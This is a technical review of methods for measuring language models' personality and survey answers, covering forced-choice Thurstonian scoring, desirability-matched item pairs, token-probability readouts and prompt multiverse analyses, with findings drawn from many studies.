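A is high on all three traits and B is low on all three, but they rank every block the same way and get identical scores. Every respondent's scores add up to 30, so nobody can score high or low on everything. Psychometricians call such scores ipsative because they compare traits only within one respondent. They can show that a language model is more extraverted than it is conscientious, but not that it is more extraverted than another model.

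Ipsative scoring also distorts the correlations between traits. A point given to one trait leaves one fewer for the others, so the scores tend to correlate negatively even if the traits don't. When k scales have equal variance, the average correlation between them is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three traits and −0.25 for the Big Five.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares showed the effect in a workplace questionnaire with 16 traits, on which 610 people both rated the statements and chose between them. They standardized the scores for each trait to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaged each person's 16 scores. These averages ranged from −1.56 to 1.44 for the ratings but only from −0.13 to 0.12 for the ipsative scores. In a second sample, of 219 call center operators, the ipsative scores for flexibility and persuasiveness had significant negative correlations with the operators'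 bonuses. The ratings had no significant negative correlations with bonuses.

### From utilities to a graded choice

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares blame the scoring, which treats a ranking as if it were a set of ratings. Their alternative, Thurstonian item response theory, builds on a model of comparison that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Each statement has a utility for each respondent, which in a personality test is how well the statement seems to fit:

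U = c + k·a·θ + e

The constant c is how readily people in general claim the statement. The keying k, the discrimination a and the trait θ have the same meaning as in the graded response model, and e is noise. The respondent chooses the statement with the higher utility. For a left statement L and a right statement R, the probability of choosing R is therefore

P(R) = Φ( (c_R − c_L + k_R·a_R·θ_R − k_L·a_L·θ_L) / √(s_R² + s_L²) )

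where θ_L and θ_R are the respondent's levels on the traits that the two statements measure, s is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve. A ranking of three statements counts as three such comparisons, and a ranking of four counts as six.

A simple choice records which statement won but not by how much. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, the respondent therefore answers on a seven-point scale, where 1 means that the left statement is much more accurate, 7 that the right one is, and 4 "About the same". Scoring takes three steps:

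u_L = k_L·a_L·θ_L and u_R = k_R·a_R·θ_R

D = (u_R − u_L) / √2

P(x ≥ j) = 1 / (1 + exp(t_j − D)), for j = 2 to 7

The first step computes the part of each utility that depends on the trait. The second subtracts one of these from the other and divides by √2, which keeps D on roughly the same scale as a single utility. The third applies the graded response model with D in place of a single trait, using six ordered thresholds, t₂ to t₇, to turn D into one of seven answers.

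Suppose a respondent with a conscientiousness of 1 and an extraversion of −0.5, where 0 is average, compares "Get chores done right away" on the left with "Make friends easily" on the right. If both discriminations are 1, D is (−0.5 − 1)/√2 = −1.06. With thresholds of −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the respondent favors the left statement with probability 0.64, gives the middle answer, 4, with probability 0.19 and favors the right statement with probability 0.17. The average answer is 3.05.

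Each pair has its own thresholds, which absorb the constants c. If all respondents find the right-hand statement a little more attractive, the thresholds move down to compensate. They can't compensate for a difference in attractiveness that varies between respondents, as it would if social desirability influenced one language model's answers more than another's. That variation would then distort the trait estimates, so the statements in a pair also have to be equally attractive.

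When Brown and Maydeu-Olivares applied Thurstonian scoring to the workplace questionnaire, people's average scores ran from −1.22 to 1.03, nearly as wide a range as the ratings gave. The significant negative correlations with bonuses also disappeared.

### Matching the statements

The inventory in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* started with 100 public-domain Big Five statements. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each one is for an adult, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). Each model rated every statement 30 times, in random order, and the researchers averaged each statement's 60 ratings. They dropped two statements about voting, which depends on politics and eligibility as well as personality, leaving 98.

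A computer program then chose 30 pairs. It first minimized the largest desirability gap within any pair, then minimized the sum of the squared gaps without increasing that largest gap. Each statement could appear only once, and the two statements in a pair had to measure different traits. Each trait had to appear in 12 pairs and each combination of two traits in three. Between 40% and 60% of the pairs had to combine a forward-keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one. The largest gap in the final inventory is 0.18 points, between "Believe that others have good intentions" and "Can say things beautifully", and the average gap is 0.03.

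The matching depends on the accuracy of the ratings, which came from two models. The models' ratings correlated 0.99 with each other, but they could share the same mistakes. The researchers therefore had both models rate 100 adjectives for which average human desirability ratings already existed, and each model's ratings correlated 0.95 with the human ones. This is strong evidence that the models' ratings reflect which traits people admire, but it doesn't test the statements themselves. Even a correlation of 0.95 across the 60 statements would leave room for matched statements to differ by much more than 0.18 in human ratings.

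Some of the pairs look doubtful. "Don't talk a lot" (4.98) is matched with "Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists" (4.90). An average near the middle could mean nobody minds the opinion, or some people admire it and others dislike it. "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" both got 9.00, the top of the scale, so the ratings can't show whether one is more attractive than the other.

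Human norms may also not be the right standard. If the aim is to stop a language model from picking the better-looking statement, the statements need to look equally good to that model. The two raters were among the nine models that later took the test, and the researchers didn't check whether the other seven would have rated the statements the same way.

Research on people has a similar gap. *Forced-choice personality measurement to reduce faking in personnel selection* (2024), a doctoral dissertation, reports that forced choice often reduces faking, but that most earlier studies provide little evidence on how well individual blocks resist it. A questionnaire could therefore do well on average while a few badly matched pairs still produce biased answers.

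### The cost of matching

Thurstonian scoring doesn't automatically recover a respondent's overall trait level. Suppose respondent A now scores +1 on every trait and respondent B scores −1 on every trait. If both statements in a pair are forward-keyed with a discrimination of 1, D is 0 for both respondents, and the pair can't distinguish them. A pair can distinguish them if the statement on the right is forward-keyed and the one on the left is reverse-keyed, because D is then 1.41 for A and −1.41 for B.

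Pairs with opposite keying are therefore useful, but they are usually easy to fake. A respondent who wants to look good will prefer "Make friends easily" (8.07) to "Shirk my duties" (1.03). Pairs that combine neuroticism with another trait are the exception, because high neuroticism is undesirable. For example, "Remain calm under pressure" is reverse-keyed for neuroticism and just as flattering as the forward-keyed "Respect others".

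The matched inventory has 12 pairs with opposite keying, the minimum the program allowed, and all 12 involve neuroticism. If we reverse that trait and call it emotional stability, both statements in each of the 30 pairs are keyed in the same direction. The inventory can then distinguish A from B (with neuroticism reversed) only through pairs whose statements differ in discrimination. For example, with discriminations of 1.2 and 0.8, raising all five traits by 1 changes D by only 0.28, compared with 1.41 in a pair with opposite keying and discriminations of 1.

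A choice between two forward-keyed statements gives less information about each trait when the traits are positively correlated. By the formulas in Brown and Maydeu-Olivares' 2011 article, if both statements have a discrimination of 1 and the traits correlate at r, the information about one trait is proportional to (1 − r)². If one of the statements is reverse-keyed, it is proportional to (1 + r)². Agreeableness and conscientiousness correlate at about 0.43 in people, so for equally uncertain choices the two values are 0.32 and 2.04, and a pair with opposite keying gives about six times as much information as a pair with the same keying.

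Faking shifts every trait toward its desirable end, and matched pairs barely register such a shift. This makes the inventory resistant to faking, but it also means the inventory gives little information about the overall level of a model's traits. In the test on nine models playing personas, matched pairs reduced the effect of faking but recovered the personas' traits somewhat less well. The shared cause suggests that a questionnaire can't both fully resist faking and fully measure overall level: if a model really is agreeable, conscientious, outgoing, open and calm, matched pairs will tend to make it look average.

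### Comparing forced choice with ratings

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, gave a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO in both formats to six models, all now at least a generation old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models. In the rating version, each model rated each statement ten times on a scale from 1 to 7. In the forced-choice version, it ranked blocks of three statements on different traits by how similar they were to its "nature as an AI". The researchers arranged the statements into five sets of blocks, so that each statement was compared with different ones, and showed every block in all six orders. They matched the statements in each block for desirability using the six models' own ratings, but allowed gaps of up to two points on a ten-point scale, which is much looser than 0.18 on a nine-point scale.

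They reported a consistency index for each format, with a maximum of 1. For ratings, the index is 1 − g/7, where g is the absolute gap between the forward-keyed and reverse-scored averages. In the additive model, g is twice the size of the bias b. The last column below gives the size of b calculated from the rating index, which doesn't show the direction of the bias.

| Model | Consistency, forced choice | Consistency, ratings | Implied bias in ratings (points on a 7-point scale) |
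|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.33 | 2.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 1.0 |

The ratings look badly biased, which supports the case against the rating scale. But the two indices measure different things, so comparing them can't show that forced choice is better. The forced-choice index measures how often a model picks the same statement when the order changes. A model that always ranked the statements in the order printed would score 0.50, and one that ranked them at random would average about 0.66. All six models scored higher than both, so their rankings depended partly on the statements. They could still have been choosing the more flattering statement each time.

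Li and colleagues also concluded that forced choice is less sensitive than ratings to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. When they varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in the forced-choice test, the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed, while those of GLM-4-9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o shifted noticeably above 0.7. Li and colleagues reported no ratings at other temperatures, so the experiment shows that some models' rankings are stable but not that rankings are more stable than ratings.

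Their third claim is that forced choice separates the models better. They base this on charts, without significance tests, and one of their examples is evidence against it, since GPT-3.5 stood out from the other models on the rating scale but resembled them in the forced-choice test. The differences between traits were clearer. Conscientiousness and agreeableness were nearly equal in the ratings but far apart in the rankings, and extraversion was much lower in the rankings. Li and colleagues think low extraversion fits the nature of a language model, which doesn't need to socialize. But they scored the rankings by adding and subtracting points, without a Thurstonian model, and ranking statements against each other pushes the trait scores apart. Extraversion may have come last only because the models preferred the statements about duty and kindness.

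In some studies the format makes little difference. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 workplace scenarios. The model either chose one of three strategies for managing the character's feelings or rated all three from 1 to 5. Every significant correlation between the characters' traits and the strategies had the same direction in both formats. This agreement was likely even if the ratings were biased, because a bias that all the characters share doesn't affect these correlations. The result is reassuring for studies of how personas differ, but it doesn't show that either format measures the level of a trait correctly.

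### Position, the midpoint and the number of answers

Forced choice removes the agree–disagree scale, but one statement still has to come before the other. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two lettered options and swapped the letters half the time. On 11 of the 18, Claude Opus 4.8 usually gave the same letter whichever option it stood for. An indifferent model would do so on about six. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on all 18. When the two models were allowed to reason, the number fell to four for each. These were value dilemmas, and the personality pairs use a graded scale instead of letters, but a model could just as easily favor one side of that scale.

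In the graded format, a model that leans toward high numbers favors the right-hand statement. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* randomized which statement appeared on which side, so that this lean wouldn't consistently favor one trait, but didn't estimate the lean's size. A researcher could estimate it by showing each pair in both orders and using the formulas for balanced keying to separate the lean from the model's preference between the statements.

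The graded scale also brings back the midpoint. A model that answers "About the same" to every pair ends up close to average on every trait, and its scores won't change when someone tells it to make a good impression. This is a realistic concern, because the audit of 37 models found that all of them overused the middle of rating scales. A plain choice between two statements has no midpoint, but it gives less information per answer.

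Forced choice gives fewer answers than ratings. The matched inventory's 60 statements produce 60 ratings but only 30 choices, and each choice has to provide information about two traits. In the workplace questionnaire, the median reliability was 0.80 for Thurstonian scores and 0.85 for ratings scored with a graded response model, even though its blocks of four gave five comparisons each. Larger blocks give more comparisons per statement, but the researcher then has to find three or four equally desirable statements on different traits. Showing all 30 pairs in both orders would take 60 prompts, as many as rating each statement once.

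## Reading token probabilities instead of generated answers

Many of the remedies so far multiply the number of prompts, and sampling increases it further. A model that samples its tokens may rate an item 4 on one run and 5 on the next, so researchers often ask each question many times and average the answers. Some avoid the repetition by reading the model's token probabilities. They treat the model's answer to an item as its whole distribution over the options, and a written answer as a single draw from it.

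*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) used both generated answers and token probabilities on a questionnaire about moral values, with 30 questions answered on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model answered as 100 personas. Asking every question ten times per persona took 30,000 requests per model. Reading the probabilities takes one request per question and persona, or 3,000 per model, and almost eliminates replies the software can't parse.

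### Computing the score

Let p₁ to p₅ be the probabilities of the answers 1 to 5, rescaled to add up to one. The expected score E and the variance V are

E = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

V = (1 − E)²·p₁ + (2 − E)²·p₂ + … + (5 − E)²·p₅

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25 to the answers 1 to 5, the expected score is 3.70, with a variance of 1.21 and a standard deviation of 1.10. Always picking the most likely token would give a score of 4.

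With a standard deviation of 1.10, the average of ten sampled answers typically misses the expected value of 3.70 by 1.10/√10, or about 0.35 points. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 484 samples. This sampling error matters most for single questions. On a 60-item scale with equally variable answers, the errors largely cancel, so one sampled answer per item typically gives a scale score within about 0.14 of the expected score.

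Temperature also changes the distribution. Sampling at temperature T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At a temperature of 0.5, the expected score in the example rises from 3.70 to 3.98, and at 0.1, which Costa and colleagues used for their main results, the model would answer 4 about 99% of the time. A single reading of the probabilities is enough to calculate the scores at every temperature. As a check, Costa and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question at three temperatures from the smallest models in two OpenAI families, and the summary measures from these samples agreed well with those calculated from the probabilities.

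### Which probabilities to read

The simplest method takes the probabilities of the first token after the prompt. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) describes two variations. One blocks every token except the valid options, which helps when a service reports probabilities for only the most likely tokens. The other starts the model's reply with "My answer is" and takes the probabilities of the next token.

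First-token probabilities cannot distinguish options that begin with the same word, such as "Agree a little" and "Agree strongly". The researcher can instead multiply the probabilities of an option's tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. Schwager and colleagues did this for labels that take more than one token.

Each extra token can only lower the product of an option's token probabilities, so some researchers adjust for length. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) does so to reduce a bias toward shorter options. A common adjustment is to average the log probabilities of the tokens, but this can overcorrect. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.50, and another has two tokens with probabilities 0.50 and 0.98. The longer option has a total probability of 0.49, so the model is about equally likely to write either. Averaging the log probabilities and converting back to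 a probability gives the longer option 0.70 and the shorter one 0.50, which wrongly suggests a clear preference for the longer option.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* applies the idea to whole replies. The prompt describes a situation, and the researchers calculate the probability of each of five prepared replies as a continuation. The prompt doesn't list the replies, so the model can't favor one because of its position or label. But a reply in common words may still get a higher probability than one that makes the same point in unusual words, which is the problem Holtzman and colleagues found with "USA" and "U.S. of A."

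Constrained generation, also called constrained decoding, produces a written answer. When each option is a single token, sampling this way at temperature 1 draws from the same rescaled probabilities that a first-token reading would give. When a service provides no probabilities, researchers estimate them from repeated answers. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" when they are available and otherwise takes ten samples at temperature 1. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the distribution, since an option with a probability of 0.05 will be missing from them about 60% of the time.

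### The biases stay in

None of these readouts corrects a bias. If a model favors the number 5 or the first option, the probabilities already include that preference, and the expected score on a forward-keyed item is still θ + b. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found their "A-bias" in first-token probabilities. Schwager and colleagues also read probabilities, so sampling noise can't explain why their models' answers changed between equivalent prompts.

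A researcher who reads probabilities still has to balance the items, shuffle the options or divide out a label prior. The first two take fewer requests than with generated answers, because each version of the prompt needs only one.

### When the model was about to write something else

Rescaling the options' probabilities to add up to one also hides their original size. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, studied an extreme case. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked the model how many out of 100 readers would answer correctly, given only a short note about the passage. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

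In one example, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave the letter "A" a probability of almost exactly 1 because it was about to answer the quoted question first. The five numbers had a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. Rescaling these tiny probabilities produced a normal-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance at predicting which questions the reader got right, scoring 0.49 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

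Guo and colleagues then began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and read the next token. The median probability of the permitted answers rose from below one half to above it on all nine models they tested, and the score for the Qwen3 models rose to 0.62. Even with this change, the forecasts were slightly less accurate than always answering 50%.

They recommend adding up the probabilities of the options before rescaling them, reading the model's unrestricted output, and checking that the options begin with different tokens in the actual prompt. In one test on Qwen3-4B, adding a space before each of five ratings raised their total probability from almost zero to 0.99. But all five ratings then began with the same space, and the readout measured only that space, so they all got the same score.

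A score can be useful even when the total probability of the answer words is tiny. lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating models' confidence, has a method that shows a model a possible answer and reads the probability of "True". On general-knowledge questions, the Qwen3 models were about to write an option label instead, and "True" and "False" together usually had a probability below one in ten million. The probability of "True" alone predicted correct answers worse than chance, but dividing it by the two words' combined probability gave a score of 0.86. A low total is therefore a warning, and only comparison with an outside standard can show whether the score still works.

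A questionnaire rarely contains a second question with its own answer instructions, although a prompt that quotes an item and asks how someone else would answer it might. Refusals are a more common risk. A model about to write "I don't have personal opinions" still gives each number some small probability, and rescaling those probabilities makes the refusal look like an opinion.

### First tokens and written answers

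Two papers from 2024 made many researchers wary of relying on first-token probabilities. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six instruction-tuned models 414 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, with the options in ten different orders. They used a trained classifier to identify the option each model chose in its written answer, then compared it with the option letter that had the highest first-token probability. The two differed on 66.2% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, but a considerable part remained when they were excluded.

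Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six. Showing them a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" mostly increased it. With that example in the prompt, the largest Llama 2 model had "C" as its most likely first token about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) shuffled the options of MMLU's knowledge questions to test how steady each kind of answer was. They measured the variation as entropy in bits. With four options, 0 means the same answer every time and 2 means an even spread across all four.

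| Model | First token differs from written answer | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Written answers were steadier than first-token answers, except for Mistral, whose first token usually matched its written answer. For the two models whose first-token and written answers disagreed more than 50% of the time, written answers also depended less on option position than first-token answers corrected with PriDe. Part of the gap came from reading the wrong token, since Llama 2 began its replies with a space and Gemma often repeated "Answer:". Reading a later token helped only slightly.

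A model's written answers can also be steady because it refuses to answer. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so its written answers there got a perfect score for lack of position bias. These models are more than two years old, and Costa and colleagues' results suggest that for some later models, written answers agree with those read from token probabilities when the prompt asks for the number first. The mismatch is easy to measure on a small sample of any new model's answers.

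### Comparing eight methods on four surveys

Ahnert and colleagues asked which method best reproduces real people's answers. They had ten open Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models predict individual respondents' answers from personal details such as age and political views. Three surveys asked how people had voted, one in the United States in 2016 and two in Germany in 2017 and 2025. The fourth, a 2021 Pew survey, had seven questions on social change with five-point scales. The study produced 32 million simulated answers.

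The table shows three of the surveys. Each gain is the difference in F1 from using first-token probabilities. F1 is a measure of accuracy that counts rare and common answers equally and has a maximum of 1. The last column shows how well the largest models' answers agreed when the options appeared as words or letters and in either order. A score of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

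| Method | US vote 2016 | German vote 2025 | Pew 2021 | Agreement across formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| First token, valid options only | +0.082 | +0.066 | −0.032 | 0.53 |
| First token after "My answer is" | +0.013 | +0.059 | −0.021 | 0.32 |
| Constrained choice | +0.148 | +0.218 | +0.015 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning, then constrained choice | +0.138 | +0.196 | +0.052 | 0.69 |
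| Model writes a probability for each option | +0.118 | +0.216 | +0.011 | 0.60 |
| Free text, then classification | +0.127 | +0.184 | +0.037 | 0.76 |
| Free text, then a probability for each option | +0.114 | +0.177 | +0.018 | 0.69 |

Ahnert and colleagues advise against the three methods based on token probabilities and recommend trying constrained generation first. Free text was about as accurate but took far more computing time. The evidence is strong for predicting votes, because the predictions were compared with what real people reported. It is weaker for rating scales, since no method beat first-token probabilities by more than about 0.05 on the Pew questions.

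They also compared the distribution of answers in groups, such as women or residents of one state. Having the model write out a probability for each option worked best overall. But on the American vote, no method came significantly closer to the real distributions than first-token probabilities, and three did significantly worse.

The instructions may explain part of the difference. For the token-probability methods, the prompt instructed the model to respond only with "the most probable answer option". A model that followed this instruction perfectly would put all its probability on one option, however uncertain it was about the person, so its token probabilities couldn't reflect how a group's answers were distributed.

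Besides blocking invalid answers, constrained choice has the advantage that the model has already begun to answer when it chooses, because it writes its choice in structured data after the field name "answer_option". A researcher could read the token probabilities at that point, but none of the eight methods does. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the gain comes from writing an answer or from where the model gives it. The study also covers only simulated people, and Ahnert and colleagues leave open whether its results apply to questions about the model itself.

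### Models that reason first, and services that hide probabilities

Reading probabilities is harder when a model reasons before it answers. The first token then belongs to the reasoning, and the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning that came before it. If r stands for one possible chain of reasoning, then

P(answer) = sum over all r of P(r) × P(answer | r)

Suppose 70% of a model's chains of reasoning lead to an answer of 4 and 30% to an answer of 2, and the model is certain of its answer by the end of each chain. Reading the token probabilities after one chain then gives a score of either 4.00 or 2.00, while the expected score is 3.40. Estimating the expected score takes many chains, so reading probabilities no longer reduces the number of samples needed.

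Models seem to become nearly certain of their answers after reasoning. In an experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a model that handles both images and text answered 200 mathematics problems, then reasoned and answered again with its earlier work still in view. After one round of this, the probability of its answer was close to 1. The effect is weaker in an ordinary single answer, and models could behave differently on opinion questions than on mathematics. In Ahnert and colleagues' study, the token-probability methods were especially prone to invalid answers on reasoning models, and reasoning did not consistently bring the predictions closer to people's answers.

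Commercial services also often limit access to the probabilities. OpenAI's service returned only the 20 most likely tokens to Costa and colleagues. When a digit was missing from the list, they gave it the probability of the least likely token returned. This slightly overstates the missing digits' probabilities, and therefore the model's uncertainty.

Access to log probabilities can be more limited in newer models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message from the GPT-5 series stating that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports getting them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, but getting an empty list when the service also enforced a structured answer format. These are users' reports, and the service may have changed since. When a model doesn't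 return log probabilities, researchers usually have to choose between constrained generation and repeated sampling, and they can't check the options' total probability.

### Probabilities in item response models

Some researchers want to combine models whose probabilities they can read with models that only return answers. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, do this with an item response model in which the probability μ of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and on the item's difficulty and discrimination. They choose the values that maximize the sum, over all answers, of

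y·log μ + (1 − y)·log(1 − μ)

For a model that only returns answers, y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a model with readable probabilities, y is the probability it gives to the right answer, such as 0.8. In simulations, adding models with readable probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding the same number of models with right-or-wrong answers. Adding right-or-wrong answers to an already precise set of probabilities could make the estimates worse.

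The method assumes that both kinds of data have the same expected value for the same model and item. First-token mismatches violate this assumption, and differences between prompts can too. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two public leaderboards, one with probabilities and one with right-or-wrong answers, and found that estimated ability shifted systematically between the two leaderboards.

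The method was designed for ability tests, where every item has a right answer. A version for personality questionnaires would need a model for graded answers, such as the graded response model, with the probabilities of all five options as data. It would also need a separate factor for the tendency to agree.

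## Repeating a questionnaire under many versions of the prompt

Token probabilities give the exact probability of each answer a model could give to one prompt. These probabilities may change if the researcher replaces "What is your opinion on" with "What is your view on", and neither wording is the correct one. Some researchers conclude that no single prompt is enough to answer a question about a model, so they run the questionnaire under every reasonable version of the prompt, a set we can call the prompt multiverse, and report all the results.

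Repeating one prompt many times is no substitute for varying its wording or shuffling the answer options. *PTCBENCH* (2026) gave each system the same personality test five times under neutral conditions. Because the scores barely varied, it concluded that the systems have a stable personality baseline, but a different prompt might have produced a different baseline.

Stable answers can also be wrong. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients from published cases. The models gave identical scores in all 50 runs for 30% of the combinations of item and condition, yet their overall scores did not match the published ones.

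### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

The method comes from psychology. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* that researchers make many choices when they process raw data, and that each combination gives a different data set and possibly a different result.

Steegen and colleagues used a study of fertility and women's religiosity as their example. Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2019) report in *increasing transparency through a multiverse analysis (and a few other things)* that the original study found fertility was related to religiosity differently in single and committed women (p = 0.012). The result depends on which women count as single and which count as highly fertile. When Steegen and colleagues repeated the analysis with reasonable alternatives to these classifications, they found that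 relying on one data set can be misleading.

Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, divide a multiverse analysis into four steps:

1. List every decision that could have gone another way.
2. Find the legitimate alternatives for each decision.
3. Combine the alternatives, and drop combinations that make no sense.
4. Run the analysis for every combination that is left.

One study found that countries that trade more with China also publish more news about it. Applying the steps to this study involved six decisions, which gave 144 combinations of choices. The estimated effect was positive in all 144, but in some of them the range of plausible values included zero. So the researchers' choices affected the statistical support for the effect but not its direction.

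Specification curve analysis, which Simonsohn and colleagues described in 2020, adds a graph and a test. A specification is one combination of choices. The researcher sorts the results of all the specifications from lowest to highest, plots them as a curve, and marks under each point which choices produced it. If one choice accounts for most of the points at one end, that choice is affecting the result. The test estimates how often a curve like this would appear if there were no real effect. Linde and colleagues mention a well-known use of the method, in which Simonsohn and colleagues showed that a link between feminine hurricane names and greater damage did not hold under other reasonable analyses.

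### A curve for one claim

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether model X is more agreeable than model Y, and identifies five choices:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Wordings from published studies | 5 |
| Option labels | 1–5, I–V, x1–x5, A–E, a–e | 5 |
| Item wording | The original and four paraphrases | 5 |
| Direction of the printed scale | Usual or reversed | 2 |
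| Readout | Token probabilities or written answer | 2 |

This gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 500 versions. If the scale has 12 agreeableness items, models X and Y answer 12,000 questions in total. For each version, the researcher subtracts Y's score from X's, and then sorts the 500 differences.

Imagine that X scores higher in 285 of the 300 versions with numeric labels, but in only 60 of the 200 versions with letters. X scores higher in 345 of the 500 versions, or 69%, and most of the letter versions are at the low end of the curve. A study that used the numbers 1 to 5 would probably have reported that X is more agreeable, and one that used A to E would probably have reported the opposite. By running all 500 versions, the researcher can see that the answer depends on the labels, which have nothing to do with agreeableness.

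The 500 versions aren't independent, because the same two models answer the same 12 items every time, and one odd item could tilt hundreds of versions. A result of 345 out of 500 is therefore weaker evidence than 345 heads in 500 coin flips, which a fair coin would almost never produce. If the models were equally agreeable, swapping their answers to an item would make no systematic difference. So the researcher can flip a coin for each item and, on heads, swap the two models' answers to it in all 500 versions. Repeating this a few thousand times and recomputing the median difference each time shows how large a median chance alone tends to produce. If the real median is larger than nearly all of these, differences between items are an unlikely explanation.

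A curve can pass this test and still be misleading. If all 12 items are forward-keyed and X is just more inclined than Y to agree with any statement, X will score higher in nearly all 500 versions, because none of the five choices varies the keying.

### The Political Compass

Much of the concern about prompts began with political questionnaires. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. It places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to force the model to pick an option, and only three had tried anything beyond repeating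 the same prompt.

The researchers tested ten models, all now old, in January 2024. When the prompt didn't force a choice, Zephyr (a small open model) and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the highest rate for any model was 76%. Of 100 invalid answers the researchers examined, 95 included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion. Forcing worked unevenly across models. Adding "or I will lose my job" made the Llama 2 models stop answering, and the GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers under any of the forcing prompts.

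The researchers then tested the two most compliant models with ten nearly identical wordings of the opening question, changing nothing else. Each model's position moved by up to about 3 units on axes that run from −10 to 10, which is more than the distance between the test's placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across the wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, did so on 14. Asking how the model "perceives" each statement made Mistral look further left and GPT-3.5 more centrist than other wordings did. A researcher comparing the two models therefore can't find a neutral wording by trial and error, because the same wording can shift them in different directions.

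Even so, both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the map under all ten wordings. Researchers who still use the test usually defend it by pointing to this kind of consistency. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, cites evidence that models lean in the same political direction across many questionnaires. That is a reasonable defense of claims about a model's political direction, but not of claims about its exact coordinates or a small difference between two models.

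When Röttger and colleagues had the two models write a blog post or opinion piece about each statement, the answers changed again. GPT-3.5 on 19 statements and Mistral on 23 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in their own text, and no statement moved the other way. We would expect this pattern if the multiple-choice format made the models more likely to agree, or if the writing task made them more likely to disagree. Averaging over the ten multiple-choice wordings would not have revealed the change, since all ten shared the format.

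They recommend testing models in the situations that matter, such as writing tasks, running extensive robustness tests, and limiting each claim to the setting tested.

### Survey questions and personality tests

Later studies varied more features of the prompt at once. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, describes one test of 2,500 configurations that combined different instructions, items, languages, option labels and orders. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, gave nine models questions from the World Values Survey, changed the questions and answer options in ten ways, and collected over 167,000 simulated interviews. All nine models favored the last option, to varying degrees. Larger models were generally more consistent, but paraphrases and combined changes still changed every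 model's answers.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave personality tests to 25 open models, with 250 random question orders and 100 paraphrases of each question. Larger models varied less from run to run in their answers to the same item, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. They take this as evidence that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behavior.

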